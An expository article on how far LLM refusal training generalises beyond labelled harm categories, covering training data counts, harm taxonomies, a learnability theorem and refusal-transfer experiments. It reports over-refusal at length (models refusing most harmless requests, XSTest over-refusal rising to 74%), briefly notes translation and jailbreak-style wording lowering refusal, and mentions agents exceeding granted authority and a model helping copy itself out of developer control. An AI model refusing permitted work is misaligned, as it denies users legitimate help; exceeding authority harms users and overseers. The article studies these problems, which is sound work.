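# How far the safety and refusal behaviour of large language models generalises beyond labelled categories

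## How language models are trained to refuse, and what a labelled category is

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build chat assistants on these models. They want the assistants to answer nearly everything people ask but decline a small share of requests, such as those for help with a fraud or a weapon. Developers teach models to refuse mostly by example. They collect harmful requests, sort them by kind of harm, pair each request with the response they want, and train the model on the pairs. This process is called refusal training, and each named kind of harm is a labelled category. Users then make requests whose wording, language or situation appears in none of the examples. How the model responds depends on what the examples contain and how far it generalises from them.

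### One request, stage by stage

Most developers keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data for every stage of its Olmo 3 family of models, so anyone can count the safety examples (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Suppose a user asks one of these models for an email that pretends to be from a bank and asks the recipient for card details.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token in a body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. After this stage, the model has no rule about the bank email. It continues the text as similar documents tend to continue, which could mean the email itself, a warning about scams, or another question. These tendencies are called the pretrained prior, and they matter again for requests that later labels don't cover. Olmo's developers also mixed some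 instructions and worked reasoning into the last part of pretraining, so the boundary with the next stage is somewhat blurred.

Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer supplies the request *x* together with a model answer *y*, here a refusal, and training lowers the quantity

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

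which is small when the model gives high probability to each successive token of the refusal. The objective is still next-token prediction. It contains the wording of one request and the wording of one refusal, and no reason connecting them unless the answer spells one out. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, this stage used 2,253,916 prompts. Safety prompts made up 86,224 of them, or 3.8%.

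In the next stage, preference tuning, the model receives two answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. In the textbook case, the chosen answer to our request is a refusal and the rejected one is the fake email. For Olmo, however, a strong model wrote the chosen answers and a much weaker one wrote the rejected answers. Safety prompts made up 11,881 of the 200,000, and what Olmo learns from them depends on how well the strong model handled each request.

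In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's version for GPT-5. Every safety-related prompt has a category label, which determines the written specification of unsafe outputs that the grader applies. One score, *s*, measures how well the answer keeps to that specification, and another, *h*, measures how much it helps the user. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product, r = h × s. If a user asks for a fake bank email, an answer that supplies a convincing one has s = 0, so its reward is 0. A bare "I can't help with that" has s = 1 but a low *h*. A refusal that also explains how to recognise and report such emails keeps s = 1 and raises *h*, so its reward is higher.

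The 104,869 prompts in Olmo's reinforcement learning covered mathematics, coding, instruction-following and general chat, with no safety category. Yet the 32B Think model's average score on six safety tests rose from 65.3 after preference tuning to 68.8 after reinforcement learning, and to 83.6 when the developers ran the same stage about three times as long. The cause is unclear, but the chat data may have included some safety prompts, since part of it came from an older collection called Tülu 3. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built on the earlier OLMo 2, lists about 61,000 safety examples that OLMo 2's training took from Tülu 3.

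Some refusals do not come from any of these stages. Anthropic runs separate classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5.1 to block dangerous uses, and acknowledges that they also block some benign ones. Users cannot always tell whether a refusal came from the model or a classifier.

### What a category contains

A harm taxonomy is a list of categories with rules attached. The industry consortium MLCommons publishes one with its safety benchmark, which Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, set out in full. It has 12 categories: five physical hazards (among them violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons), five nonphysical ones (among them hate and privacy), and two "contextual" ones, sexual content and specialised advice, which a developer may switch off where they do not apply. Each category draws its line through responses, as four of them show:

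| Category | A response may | A response may not |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crimes | describe such crimes or inform about them | enable, encourage or endorse fraud, theft, hacking and similar acts |
| Suicide and self-harm | inform about the subject; support risky acts not meant as self-harm, such as extreme sports | enable, encourage or endorse suicide, self-injury or disordered eating |
| Defamation | repeat damaging claims about a living person that appear true | make verifiably false claims likely to injure a living person's reputation |
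| Specialised advice | advise on medical, legal, financial or electoral matters with a disclaimer | give the same advice without one |

The second taxonomy, from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), is finer, with 44 categories in four domains: hate speech, help with crimes or torts, potentially inappropriate topics, and potentially unqualified advice. The researchers merged the categories of ten earlier datasets, used GPT-4 to sort the old test requests into the merged categories, and had four authors revise the list by hand until none of them wanted further changes. Our bank email belongs to "nonviolent crimes" in the first taxonomy, next to arson and drug-making, and to "fraud" in the second. A developer who reports good coverage of nonviolent crimes may therefore have very few examples of any one crime. The ten older datasets were uneven in this way, with fraud nearly three times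 as well represented as self-harm.

Taxonomies also reflect choices that reasonable people disagree about. Xie and colleagues note that hate speech can be a crime in Germany, while the First Amendment often protects it in the United States. They tested more than 50 models in 2024, and only Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently refused to give legal advice.

Some refusals have nothing to do with harm. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals into 16 categories under two headings. "Should not" refusals are based on a rule, which may come from the law, someone's privacy, a policy against explicit content, or an instruction from the developer who deployed the model. "Cannot" refusals occur when the model lacks the skill, the information or the right kind of output, or when the question makes no sense. The paper aimed for categories that were both exhaustive and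 mutually exclusive, but it concludes that this is impossible and lets them overlap. For example, a text-only model's refusal to produce an explicit picture falls under both headings.

The distinction affects the counts above because CoCoNot, one of the three sources of Olmo's safety prompts, covers more than safety. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset as having five categories of refusal, with 26 subcategories. Safety is one of the five, and the others include incomplete questions and tasks that the model does not support. Some of the 3.8% therefore teaches a model to admit its limits, which is different from teaching it to decline to write the bank email.

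### The notation, and two ways to be wrong

Let X be the set of all requests a model could receive, each with its context, such as the developer's instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation. A policy defines a subset H of X, the requests that the model should not fulfil and so should refuse. Developers label only a finite sample x₁, …, xₙ from X as inside or outside H. Training on this sample, together with the model's earlier training, produces a function B(x), the probability that the model refuses request x.

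Ideally B(x) is 1 everywhere in H and 0 everywhere else. There are two ways to fall short:

- for a request inside H, the model may answer, with probability 1 − B(x);
- for a request outside H, the model may refuse, with probability B(x).

The unsafe-response rate is roughly how often a model fails to refuse harmful test requests. The match is only rough because an answer that isn't a refusal can still be useless to a criminal. The over-refusal rate is how often the model refuses harmless requests. Both rates depend on which requests the tester picked.

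Jain and colleagues found a way to measure something close to B(x) directly. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on answers that each began with a marker, one for refusals and another for ordinary replies. The trained model assigns a probability to the refusal marker before it writes anything else, and the developer can set a threshold T above which the model refuses. Lowering T makes the model refuse more of the requests it should refuse, but also more of those it should answer. Adding "contrast" examples to the training data, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, improved this trade-off, even with one such example for every ten refusals.

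The same trade-off appears between training stages. After supervised fine-tuning, the 32B Olmo 3.1 Instruct model refused 83.5% of the harmful requests in WildJailbreak, a test whose requests imitate attempts to get round safety training, and answered 86.9% of the harmless ones written in the same style. After preference tuning, it refused only 51.5% of the harmful requests but answered 99.6% of the harmless ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of error is.

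An average safety score can hide how often a model refuses harmless requests. In the comparison by Ettinger and colleagues, K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, had the highest overall safety score among the reasoning models, 88.5. It refused 99.6% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones.

H is also an idealisation. Yuan and colleagues describe two requests to OpenAI's earlier model o3 for the same technical information, one worded neutrally and the other more suspiciously. The model answered the first in full and refused the second. If the danger lies in the information, at least one of those decisions was wrong, and sorting requests by apparent intent is prone to this kind of error. This is their main reason for grading outputs instead, which also allows a third kind of response between answering and refusing, in which the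 model gives general guidance but leaves out operational detail. Most experiments on generalisation still score each response as either an answer or a refusal, so B(x) describes them well enough.

### Running and scoring a refusal test

A tester sends a fixed list of requests to the model and has people or another model judge each response. AILuminate's official list has 12,000 requests, 1,000 per category, and MLCommons keeps it confidential so that developers cannot train on it. Each request is in English and has no follow-up. A group of language models, fine-tuned or instructed for the job, judges the responses, and people check a small share. SORRY-Bench is smaller, with 440 requests, ten per category. It counts a response as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that helps with the request, and as refusal if it doesn't, regardless of whether the response opens with an apology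 or with "Sure".

Tests like these measure only the first error, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of the second error. It has 250 safe questions that look dangerous, 25 in each of ten types. One type uses words with a second, violent meaning; another places violence in a video game; others ask for definitions, for historical facts, or for the private details of fictional characters. *XSTest* also includes 200 unsafe questions, made by slightly editing the safe ones, to catch models that answer everything. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running program) is paired with one about killing a person.

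Two of the XSTest paper's authors labelled each response as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal, and they agreed on at least 93.8% of cases for every model. Llama 2, run with Meta's original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Those figures are old, and developers now routinely track both over-refusal and harmful compliance. Anthropic, for example, reports over-refusal on benign requests alongside harmless-response rates on harmful ones for Claude Opus 5. But a model that does well on one set of harmless requests may not do well on another. K2-V2 refused nearly all the harmless requests in WildJailbreak but scored 87.9% on XSTest, so it must have answered at least three quarters of the safe questions there.

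### Four kinds of novelty

A request is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the training data, and it can be unlike in several respects that call for different evidence.

The topic of a request may be new, as when a model with labels for fraud and weapons receives a request about cruelty to animals, a part of H where it has no examples. The topic may also be familiar but the wording or language new. Xie and colleagues rewrote each of their 440 requests in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings and translation, and found that refusal rates varied significantly. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) reports that translation alone raised Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct's share of unsafe answers from 0% to 13.7% on one set of requests.

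In a new setting, the request stays the same but its context changes. For example, the developer instructions may be different, the conversation may be long, or the model may be running in a coding tool instead of a chat window. Anthropic found that in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

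A new task is the largest step, because there may be no harmful request to refuse. An agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) might be told to tidy an inbox and come across material it could misuse. Its options go beyond answering or refusing, so a broader measure of acceptable conduct has to replace B(x).

For the first three kinds, the question is whether B(x) follows H at points without labels. The labels alone do not guarantee this, because no finite sample covers every request, and many functions agree on every labelled example but disagree elsewhere. So if a model refuses a kind of harm that was absent from its refusal training, something other than a label for that harm produced the refusal. It could be a general notion of harm that the examples brought out, a habit from pretraining, or merely wording similar to that of the labelled examples, and each of these would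 fail on different requests.

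## Whether labelled examples can fix what counts as harmful

The case against relying on labels rests on five claims. Users can send an unlimited number of different requests. Whether a request is harmful depends on intent and context as well as wording. New harms appear after training. Labellers and policies differ on known harms. Finally, any finite set of labels fits more than one boundary. If all five claims hold, labelled examples alone cannot determine the boundary of H, the set of requests a model should refuse. All five are at least partly true, but some support this conclusion much less than they seem to.

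### Endless requests

No list of labelled requests will contain every version of the request for a fake bank email. A user could name any of several thousand banks, ask in Welsh, ask for a text message instead of an email, or present the request as a scene in a screenplay.

An infinite set of harmful requests can still have a simple boundary. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) gives the example of all strings that contain the word "bomb". There are infinitely many, yet a model could easily avoid them, although this rule would also exclude most histories of the Second World War. Similarly, a model that has learned that impersonating a bank to get card details is fraud doesn't need a separate label for each bank. The number of possible requests becomes a problem only when new requests involve considerations that the labelled ones did not.

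### Intent and context

Whether a task is harmful can depend on the intent behind it. The benchmark *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) holds a task fixed and varies the intent, which may be benign, malicious or dual-use (compatible with good and bad ends). A single label for the task would be wrong for at least one of these versions. Models that looked safe on average treated matched versions of the same task inconsistently, and a minor paraphrase could flip their behaviour.

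Grading outputs, as Yuan and colleagues do, avoids much of this difficulty, because a text that would be safe in anyone's hands is safe whoever asked for it. Li and Zhao (2026) argue more generally in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that the harm in content is a function of the output alone. On this view, a piece of disinformation is equally harmful whoever requested it, and a model can in principle learn the function from outputs paired with harm labels. This seems right for instructions for making a nerve agent, but less so for a schedule of somebody's daily movements, which helps their carer but endangers them if a stalker gets it. A policy based only on the output has to treat the carer and the stalker alike, so it will be too strict with the carer or too lax with the stalker.

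Actions are harder to label than text. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's account. The deletion is fine if the user asked for it and harmful if the user asked only for a report on the account, but the command is the same string in both cases. Li and Zhao write auth(a) for the authority that an action *a* exercises and A for the authority the user granted. The action oversteps whenever auth(a) is not contained in A. Since A does not appear in the command, labels on commands cannot teach a model to stay within it.

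Li and Zhao conclude that nobody can train this kind of safety into a model, and that separate software should check each action against the permissions granted. That conclusion is stronger than their argument supports, because developers can often write the permissions into the model's instructions, and a model could then learn from examples that show both the permissions and the action. But since every example would have to specify both, the labels would have to cover more cases.

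### Harms that appear after training

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) imagines a drug company that asks an AI system to optimise a protein interaction for a therapy. As far as anyone knows, the task is harmless. Later, a pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same help becomes dual-use. No labeller could have given the original request a permanently correct label, because the pathogen had not yet emerged.

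Großmann points out that negligence law judges conduct by what people could have known at the time, and he recommends the same standard for AI. The original label would not count as a mistake under that standard, but a trained model keeps applying it after the world has changed.

Developers respond by adding categories. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* is a classifier that screens the requests and responses of other models. It follows an MLCommons taxonomy of 13 hazards, plus a fourteenth, code interpreter abuse, which Meta added to cover models that use a tool to run code. For the new category, Meta had one language model write safe and unsafe prompts and another, without safety training, carry them out. This works, but only after someone has noticed the harm, collected data and retrained the classifier.

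A written policy is quicker to change than a set of labelled examples. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes classifiers that read the developer's policy each time they judge a text, so the developer can revise the policy without retraining. OpenAI recommends them when harms are new or changing, or when a developer has too few samples to train on.

This flexibility can come with lower accuracy, however. *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025) describes an internal OpenAI test in which a classifier had to label each text correctly under several policies at once, with a single error counting as failure. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of texts. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than one that reasons from the policy. The appearance of new harms is therefore a reason to distrust old labels on new topics,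 but not to give up labels for long-standing harms such as fraud.

### Disagreement, and a gap in a real taxonomy

People also disagree about familiar topics. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) compares a civics tutor with a public-sector assistant. Both may run on the same model, and both should answer factual questions about an election, but they may need different rules on political persuasion. In cases like this, H covers only part of a topic, and the topic's name doesn't specify which part.

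Llama Guard 3's elections category shows how much a named category can leave out. It covers "factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes", including when, where and how to vote. This would include a message telling voters that the polls close at noon when they close at eight. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that the definition excludes persuasion and targeted manipulation. It therefore doesn't cover a set of messages tailored to one group's anxieties to turn them against a candidate, if the messages say nothing false about voting.

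Some manipulation would still fall under other categories. For instance, threats count as non-violent crimes, and messages that demean an ethnic group count as hate. But calm, factually accurate and carefully targeted manipulation matches none of the 14 categories. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* (2025) shows the same wording for Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, so the gap remained in that version.

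Meta may have intended this, since persuading voters is an ordinary part of politics and many developers would not want a classifier to block it. The gap matters most when other developers use the classifier to select or check their own training data. As López-Ávila and colleagues observe, a method that defines safety as agreement with a guard model can't make a distinction that the guard model doesn't make.

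Even when a category covers a request, labellers may disagree about whether the request is harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on its own classifier, examines the harmful prompts that the classifier seemed to miss on public benchmarks and attributes most of these apparent misses to wrong labels. Astroware AI has an incentive to reach this conclusion because it is judging its own classifier's errors. Still, the finding fits Meta's warning that comparisons between such classifiers are difficult because "each model is built on its own policy".

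A developer can adopt one policy for a product and label examples consistently without everyone agreeing on that policy. This deals with most disagreement between policies, but it doesn't settle what the policy implies for a hard case, and somebody still has to choose the policy. Großmann discusses a proposal to choose it by a fair process instead of looking for the single right set of values. He finds this more plausible, but notes that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

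### How many labels would full coverage take?

An illustrative count shows what happens when these considerations combine. Suppose a developer distinguishes 50 kinds of harm, 20 languages, 10 formats (an email, a poem, a piece of code), 10 settings (a chat window, a coding tool) and 5 intents. The number of combinations, or cells, is

50 × 20 × 10 × 10 × 5 = 500,000.

At 20 labelled examples per cell, the developer needs 10 million labels. One more yes-or-no feature of the context, such as whether the user has proved they are a doctor, doubles this to 20 million. Ten such features would multiply the original figure by 1,024. The inputs are invented, but any reasonable ones lead to the same kind of growth.

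Real datasets are far smaller than this. The 86,224 safety prompts in Olmo 3 Think's supervised fine-tuning would leave more than four fifths of the 500,000 cells empty, even if no two prompts fell in the same cell. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a much more systematic dataset of 1,259,451 records in 46 languages, covering 46 written policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. If the records were spread evenly, each pairing of subcategory and language would have about nine, to be divided further among formats and settings. Pipelines can also lose examples before training. López-Ávila and colleagues found that theirs silently dropped prompts that failed to produce an acceptable refusal.

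But the count makes the strong assumption that a label in one cell teaches the model nothing about any other cell. If the model instead learned each factor separately and combined them without error, the developer would need examples of only 50 + 20 + 10 + 10 + 5 = 95 values, or 1,900 labels at 20 each. For example, a model that has learned what fraud is and can read Portuguese might need no examples of fraud in Portuguese.

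The number of labels a developer needs lies somewhere between 1,900 and 10 million, which is a very rough estimate. The translation test on Olmo described earlier gives some idea of where in that range it falls. Fewer of the model's answers were safe after the change of language, but most still were, so much of what it had learned carried over. The number of labels needed depends much more on how much carries over in this way than on the number of cells.

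### Many boundaries for the same labels

A classifier trained on labelled examples is not given the policy behind the labels. According to OpenAI, it has to infer the policy from what the examples marked unsafe have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If every fraud example in the training data involves a bank, then "refuse impersonation for money" and "refuse anything shady about banks" fit the data equally well. Adding an example about a fake charity would eliminate the second rule, but other rules would still fit. In practice, pretraining makes a model more likely to learn some of these rules than others.

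Anastasopoulos and colleagues give a precise answer for an idealised learner. They build on E. Mark Gold's 1967 framework for studying when a learner can work out a language from examples. A language here is a set of strings. The target language K contains the strings the learner is supposed to produce, and the harmful language H may overlap with it. (This H contains outputs, unlike the H above, which contained requests.) The safe language, K ∖ H, is everything in K that is not in H.

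An adversary picks languages K and H from two infinite lists of candidates, which also contain the safe language the learner must identify. The adversary then reveals examples one at a time, marking each 1 if it belongs to K or 0 if it belongs to H. A string that belongs to both may appear with a 1 long before it appears with a 0. After each example, the learner guesses the safe language, and it succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on.

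No learner can succeed at this in general. The proof uses integers in place of strings, which makes no difference, because one could rename every integer as a string. The adversary starts by marking all the integers, in the order 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on, as members of K. In between, it marks 0, 2, 4 and the other non-negative even numbers as harmful. What it does next depends on the learner's guesses, and the play runs down the rows of this table:

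| Numbers marked harmful | Safe language, if nothing else is harmful |
|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, … | 1, 3, 5, … and −1, −2, −3, … |
| the same, and −1 | 1, 3, 5, … and −2, −3, −4, … |
| the same, and −1, −2 | 1, 3, 5, … and −3, −4, −5, … |
| … | … |
| the same, and every negative number | 1, 3, 5, … only |

The adversary waits until the learner guesses the safe language in the first row. If the learner never does, the adversary never marks a negative number as harmful, so the first row was correct and the learner has failed. If the learner does guess it, the adversary marks −1 as harmful, which makes the guess wrong, and waits until the learner guesses the language in the second row. It then marks −2 as harmful, and so on.

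If the learner stops at some row without ever guessing that row's answer, the adversary also stops there and the learner never gets it right. Otherwise, the learner keeps moving through the rows forever. Every negative number then eventually turns out to be harmful, the last row is the true one, and the learner has guessed wrongly infinitely often.

A cautious learner fails too. If it guesses "positive odd numbers only" from the start, the adversary has no reason to leave the first row, where that guess is wrong because all the negative numbers are safe. A 1 means only that a number belongs to K, and the number may still be harmful, so no number of examples can establish that a negative number is safe.

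When there is no harmful language to avoid, producing correct strings is easier than identifying the whole language they come from. Gold had shown that a learner can't always identify the language, but Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that it can eventually produce only new, correct strings from any language on any list of candidate languages. Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that adding a harmful language, H, removes this advantage.

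The proof shows that a safe generator would solve Gold's problem. Gold's learner can't identify the true language because its examples never rule out a larger language that contains it. Suppose a generator worked for every target language K and harmful language H. One could give it two candidate languages, calling the first the target and the second harmful, and see whether it could produce anything that is in the first but not the second. If it couldn't, the first language would lie inside the second. By repeating this test, one could put the candidates in order, always guess the smallest that fits the examples, and eventually identify the true language. Since Gold proved that no method can do this in general, no such generator exists.

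### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the worst case. The adversary chooses the languages and the order of the examples to defeat one particular learner, and the learner has no reason to favour one candidate over another. It gets no feedback on its guesses. It also has to be exactly right forever, so misplacing a single string counts as failure just as much as misplacing half of them. The theorem therefore does not predict how often a model will err on next week's requests. Developers do not arrange their data to mislead their own models, but some users do search for places where a model has the boundary wrong, so the worst case also matters in practice.

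Refusal datasets also contain requests labelled as harmless, which this learner lacks. Gold showed that a learner given examples of both what is in a language and what is outside it can solve problems that are impossible with only examples of what is in it. This is a good reason to collect harmless examples near the boundary, where they rule out the most candidate definitions of "harmful".

Some versions of the problem are solvable even without such examples. Anastasopoulos and colleagues show that a learner can generate safely if K ∖ H is infinite for every pair of candidates. It does this by using the smallest plausible K and the largest plausible H. The integer example meets this condition. A learner that produces only new positive odd numbers will never produce anything harmful, even though it can never find out which negative numbers are safe.

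A chat assistant is in a somewhat similar position, because it can nearly always decline. But the guarantee covers only safety and does not limit how much permitted material the learner gives up. K2-V2, which refused nearly everything in WildJailbreak, harmful or not, behaved rather like the learner that sticks to odd numbers. The guarantee therefore leaves the hard part of the problem unsolved, which is making an assistant useful as well as safe.

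*On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) studies versions of ordinary generation with prompts and with feedback, which are closer to how people use language models. It shows that when the list of candidate languages is finite, some fixed number of examples is always enough, regardless of the target language or the order of the examples. The result doesn't cover harmful languages, but it suggests that the infinite lists matter a good deal. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), however, argue in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* that, in the worst case, no efficient procedure can even approximate the number of mistakes a model will make on restricted requests.

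The theorem refutes the claim that enough labels must eventually determine any boundary for any learner. Labels may still work well when the boundary is fairly simple and the learner tends to generalise sensibly.

### What labels can do well

Labels work best for narrow faults that people can define. This is consistent with the theorem, under which safe generation is possible whenever the overlap between K and H is finite. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that narrow definitions of safety are achievable, but that an overly broad definition of harm can make safe generation impossible. Großmann agrees that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

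Narrow rules also have practical advantages. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Anthropic writes that clear rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make it harder for users to manipulate the model. Anthropic also accepts that "Rules often fail to anticipate every situation", which is the argument from coverage. But if a model has one known fault, such as printing other people's card numbers, training it on a few thousand examples of that fault would probably correct it better than training it on a discussion of good judgement.

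For broader harms, labelled examples need to cover the different types of request, and which requests are labelled matters as much as how many. *HaloGuard 1.0* pairs every harmful subcategory with a harmless twin that keeps the topic and the alarming vocabulary but changes the intent or the framing, for example to journalism or clinical work. Each pair gives the classifier evidence about where the boundary between harmful and harmless requests lies, and prevents it from relying on vocabulary alone.

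On seven benchmarks the smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, missed 9.5% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless ones. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that were correct, was 90.9, the highest of the open classifiers tested, some of which were more than 30 times as large. This shows that careful placement of labels can make up for a great deal of model size. The result gives little evidence about how an assistant would handle a new kind of harm, because those benchmarks mostly contain familiar harms and the system screens requests without answering them.

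An essay from January 2026, *Broadening the training set for alignment*, offers a useful way of thinking about where the missing examples are. Its author used to work in a laboratory that trained neural networks to recognise objects, including forks, and pictures the training data as an island:

- A familiar fork under slightly different lighting is on dry land.
- A four-tined fork is in a lake if the network has trained on forks with three and five tines, because there are examples on both sides of it.
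- A fork with two or six tines is in a bay if the training forks had three to five. It resembles the training data in every respect except the number of tines, where it lies outside the range.
- A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a glass table, is far out to sea.

A developer who has labelled mild and severe examples of one kind of fraud can reasonably hope that the model will handle a moderate example. The developer has less reason to hope that examples of refusing to write fake bank emails will teach an agent what to do with a company's payroll, because that situation is far outside what the examples cover.

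The essay recommends that developers add new kinds of decision to the data, including high-stakes ones such as whether to help a user copy the model out of its developer's control. It also recommends varying details that should make no difference, such as a scenario's length and context. The data need not cover every combination. The author expects even a small proportion of broader examples to help, at little cost.

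The author warns that training a model to state that it has a certain goal may give false confidence if most of its other training rewards something else, and that a capable model might eventually notice the conflict. There is also little direct evidence, since most of the experiments the essay draws on concern vision, robotics or following ordinary instructions. The author proposes starting with simple experiments that vary the training set and then test the model on decisions the training left out.

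## How refusal of one topic spreads to other topics

In some experiments, researchers train a model to refuse one topic and then ask it about others. Refusal should spread to some of these topics but not to others, so what counts as a good result depends on the topic.

Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse every question about rivers. It should then refuse questions about the Nile, which is a river, but still answer questions about oceans. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, use this example to introduce two measures:

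- **Generalisation** is the share of questions about a concept's descendants (its subtypes and instances, such as the Nile) that the model refuses.
- **Specificity** is the share of questions about its siblings (oceans) and ancestors (bodies of water) that the model answers.

In the earlier notation, generalisation is the average of B(x) over the descendants, and specificity is the average of 1 − B(x) over the siblings and ancestors. A model that refuses everything has perfect generalisation and zero specificity, so neither number is very informative alone.

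### Rivers instead of weapons

Vasisht and colleagues built their benchmark, SELECT, entirely from harmless concepts. Models normally answer questions about a harmless concept such as rivers, so if one starts refusing them, the technique being tested is responsible. The cause would be less clear with weapons, because chat models already refuse many requests about them. If a model trained to refuse questions about pistols also refuses questions about rifles, its earlier safety training may be the cause. SELECT has 394 single concepts, taken from a database that records which concepts are kinds or instances of others, and 156 combinations, such as the damage that nylon production does to rivers.

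They compared five ways of making a model refuse a concept. Two of these are prompts: a plain instruction, and the same instruction with six worked examples. Activation steering changes the model's internal activity as it runs, pushing it towards refusal when a question seems to be about the concept. The other two are supervised fine-tuning, alone or followed by preference tuning. The researchers tried the prompts on six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. The other techniques need access to a model's weights, so they tried those on only four. The averages over models were:

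| Technique | Refused: target concept | Refused: descendants | Answered: siblings and ancestors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 74% | 51% | 85% |
| Instruction with examples | 94% | 73% | 75% |
| Activation steering | 87% | 61% | 86% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87% | 79% | 69% |
| Fine-tuning, then preference tuning | 63% | 46% | 85% |

Refusal of the target exceeded 80% in 16 of the 24 pairings of technique and model. Refusal of descendants was 19 percentage points lower on average. With supervised fine-tuning, the gap was only 7 points, but the fine-tuned models also refused nearly a third of the questions they should have answered.

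Results varied widely between models. When given the instruction with examples, GPT-4o refused 99.7% of questions about the target and 79.6% of those about its descendants, but answered 94.6% of those about neighbouring topics. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, refused almost all questions about the target and its descendants, but also refused three quarters of the questions it should have answered.

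The 7-point loss makes fine-tuning seem to generalise better than it does, because the fine-tuning data contained 20 questions about the target and 20 about its descendants. A model learning to refuse "rivers" would therefore have seen refusals about particular rivers. The worked examples and the steering data also included some descendants. Only the plain instruction gave no examples of descendants, and refusal fell by 23 points with that method.

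Vasisht and colleagues tested whether the models failed to generalise because they misclassified concepts. They asked each model whether one concept was an instance, subtype or category of another. Wrong answers could account for only about 35% of the failures. In most cases, then, a model that had learned to refuse questions about rivers could correctly class the Nile as a river and still answer a question about it.

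Supervised fine-tuning had the best balance of the five techniques for single concepts but the worst for combinations of concepts. After fine-tuning, models refused 90% of questions about the descendants of a combination, but answered only 48% of questions about its siblings and ancestors. This matters for safety because most harmful requests are combinations. For example, banks and emails are both acceptable topics, and only a particular way of combining them is fraud.

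### Training on politics alone

SELECT can't show whether refusal spreads between topics that share only their harmfulness. Propaganda and malware, for example, have little else in common, but a model trained to refuse requests for one might also refuse requests for the other if it has some general notion of harm.

López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to refuse harmful political requests, such as those for propaganda or targeted persuasion, while still answering factual questions about politics. The model wrote its own refusals for the training data. The researchers gave it each harmful request with an added instruction to refuse, used a classifier called WildGuard to check that the reply was a refusal, and then trained the model on the request and the refusal.

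With one attempt per request, this procedure failed for 8,009 of 40,293 requests (19.88%). The model tends to answer these requests even when told not to, so they may be the ones where it most needs training. López-Ávila and colleagues retried them with stronger instructions, which left 79 failures (0.20% of the original total), but they don't claim that recovering these requests produced a better final model.

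After four passes through the more complete data, the model refused 84.75% of harmful political test requests, up from 9.47%. Its average unsafe-response rate on three general benchmarks (HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak) fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But over-refusal on XSTest, the set of 250 safe questions that look dangerous, rose from 2% (5 questions) to 74% (185 questions), so the drop in unsafe responses alone would overstate how much training on politics improved the model's behaviour on other topics.

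### A concept of harm or a habit of refusing

The model may have learned something general about harm from the political examples, or it may just have become much more likely to refuse. López-Ávila and colleagues conclude that they can't separate the improvement in safety from the rise in over-refusal.

A rough calculation rules out the simplest version of the second explanation. If training had made the model refuse about three quarters of everything it used to answer, harmful or not, its unsafe-response rate would have fallen from 26% to around 7%. It fell to 0.14%, so the model was refusing harmful requests more readily than the safe questions in XSTest. This doesn't show that the model recognised harm, because refusing anything with alarming vocabulary could produce the same pattern.

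Results from other training mixtures suggest that a general tendency to refuse explains much of the improvement. One mixture also included general harmless requests and harmless political questions. After twelve passes, the model still refused 82.8% of harmful political requests, and its over-refusal rate on XSTest was only 13.2%. But its unsafe-response rate on the general benchmarks was 18.2%, so less than a third of the earlier improvement remained.

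I would not read too much into this comparison, partly because the two models had different amounts of training. The researchers also trained the model to stay close to its original behaviour on the harmless requests, which may have preserved some of its willingness to answer harmful ones.

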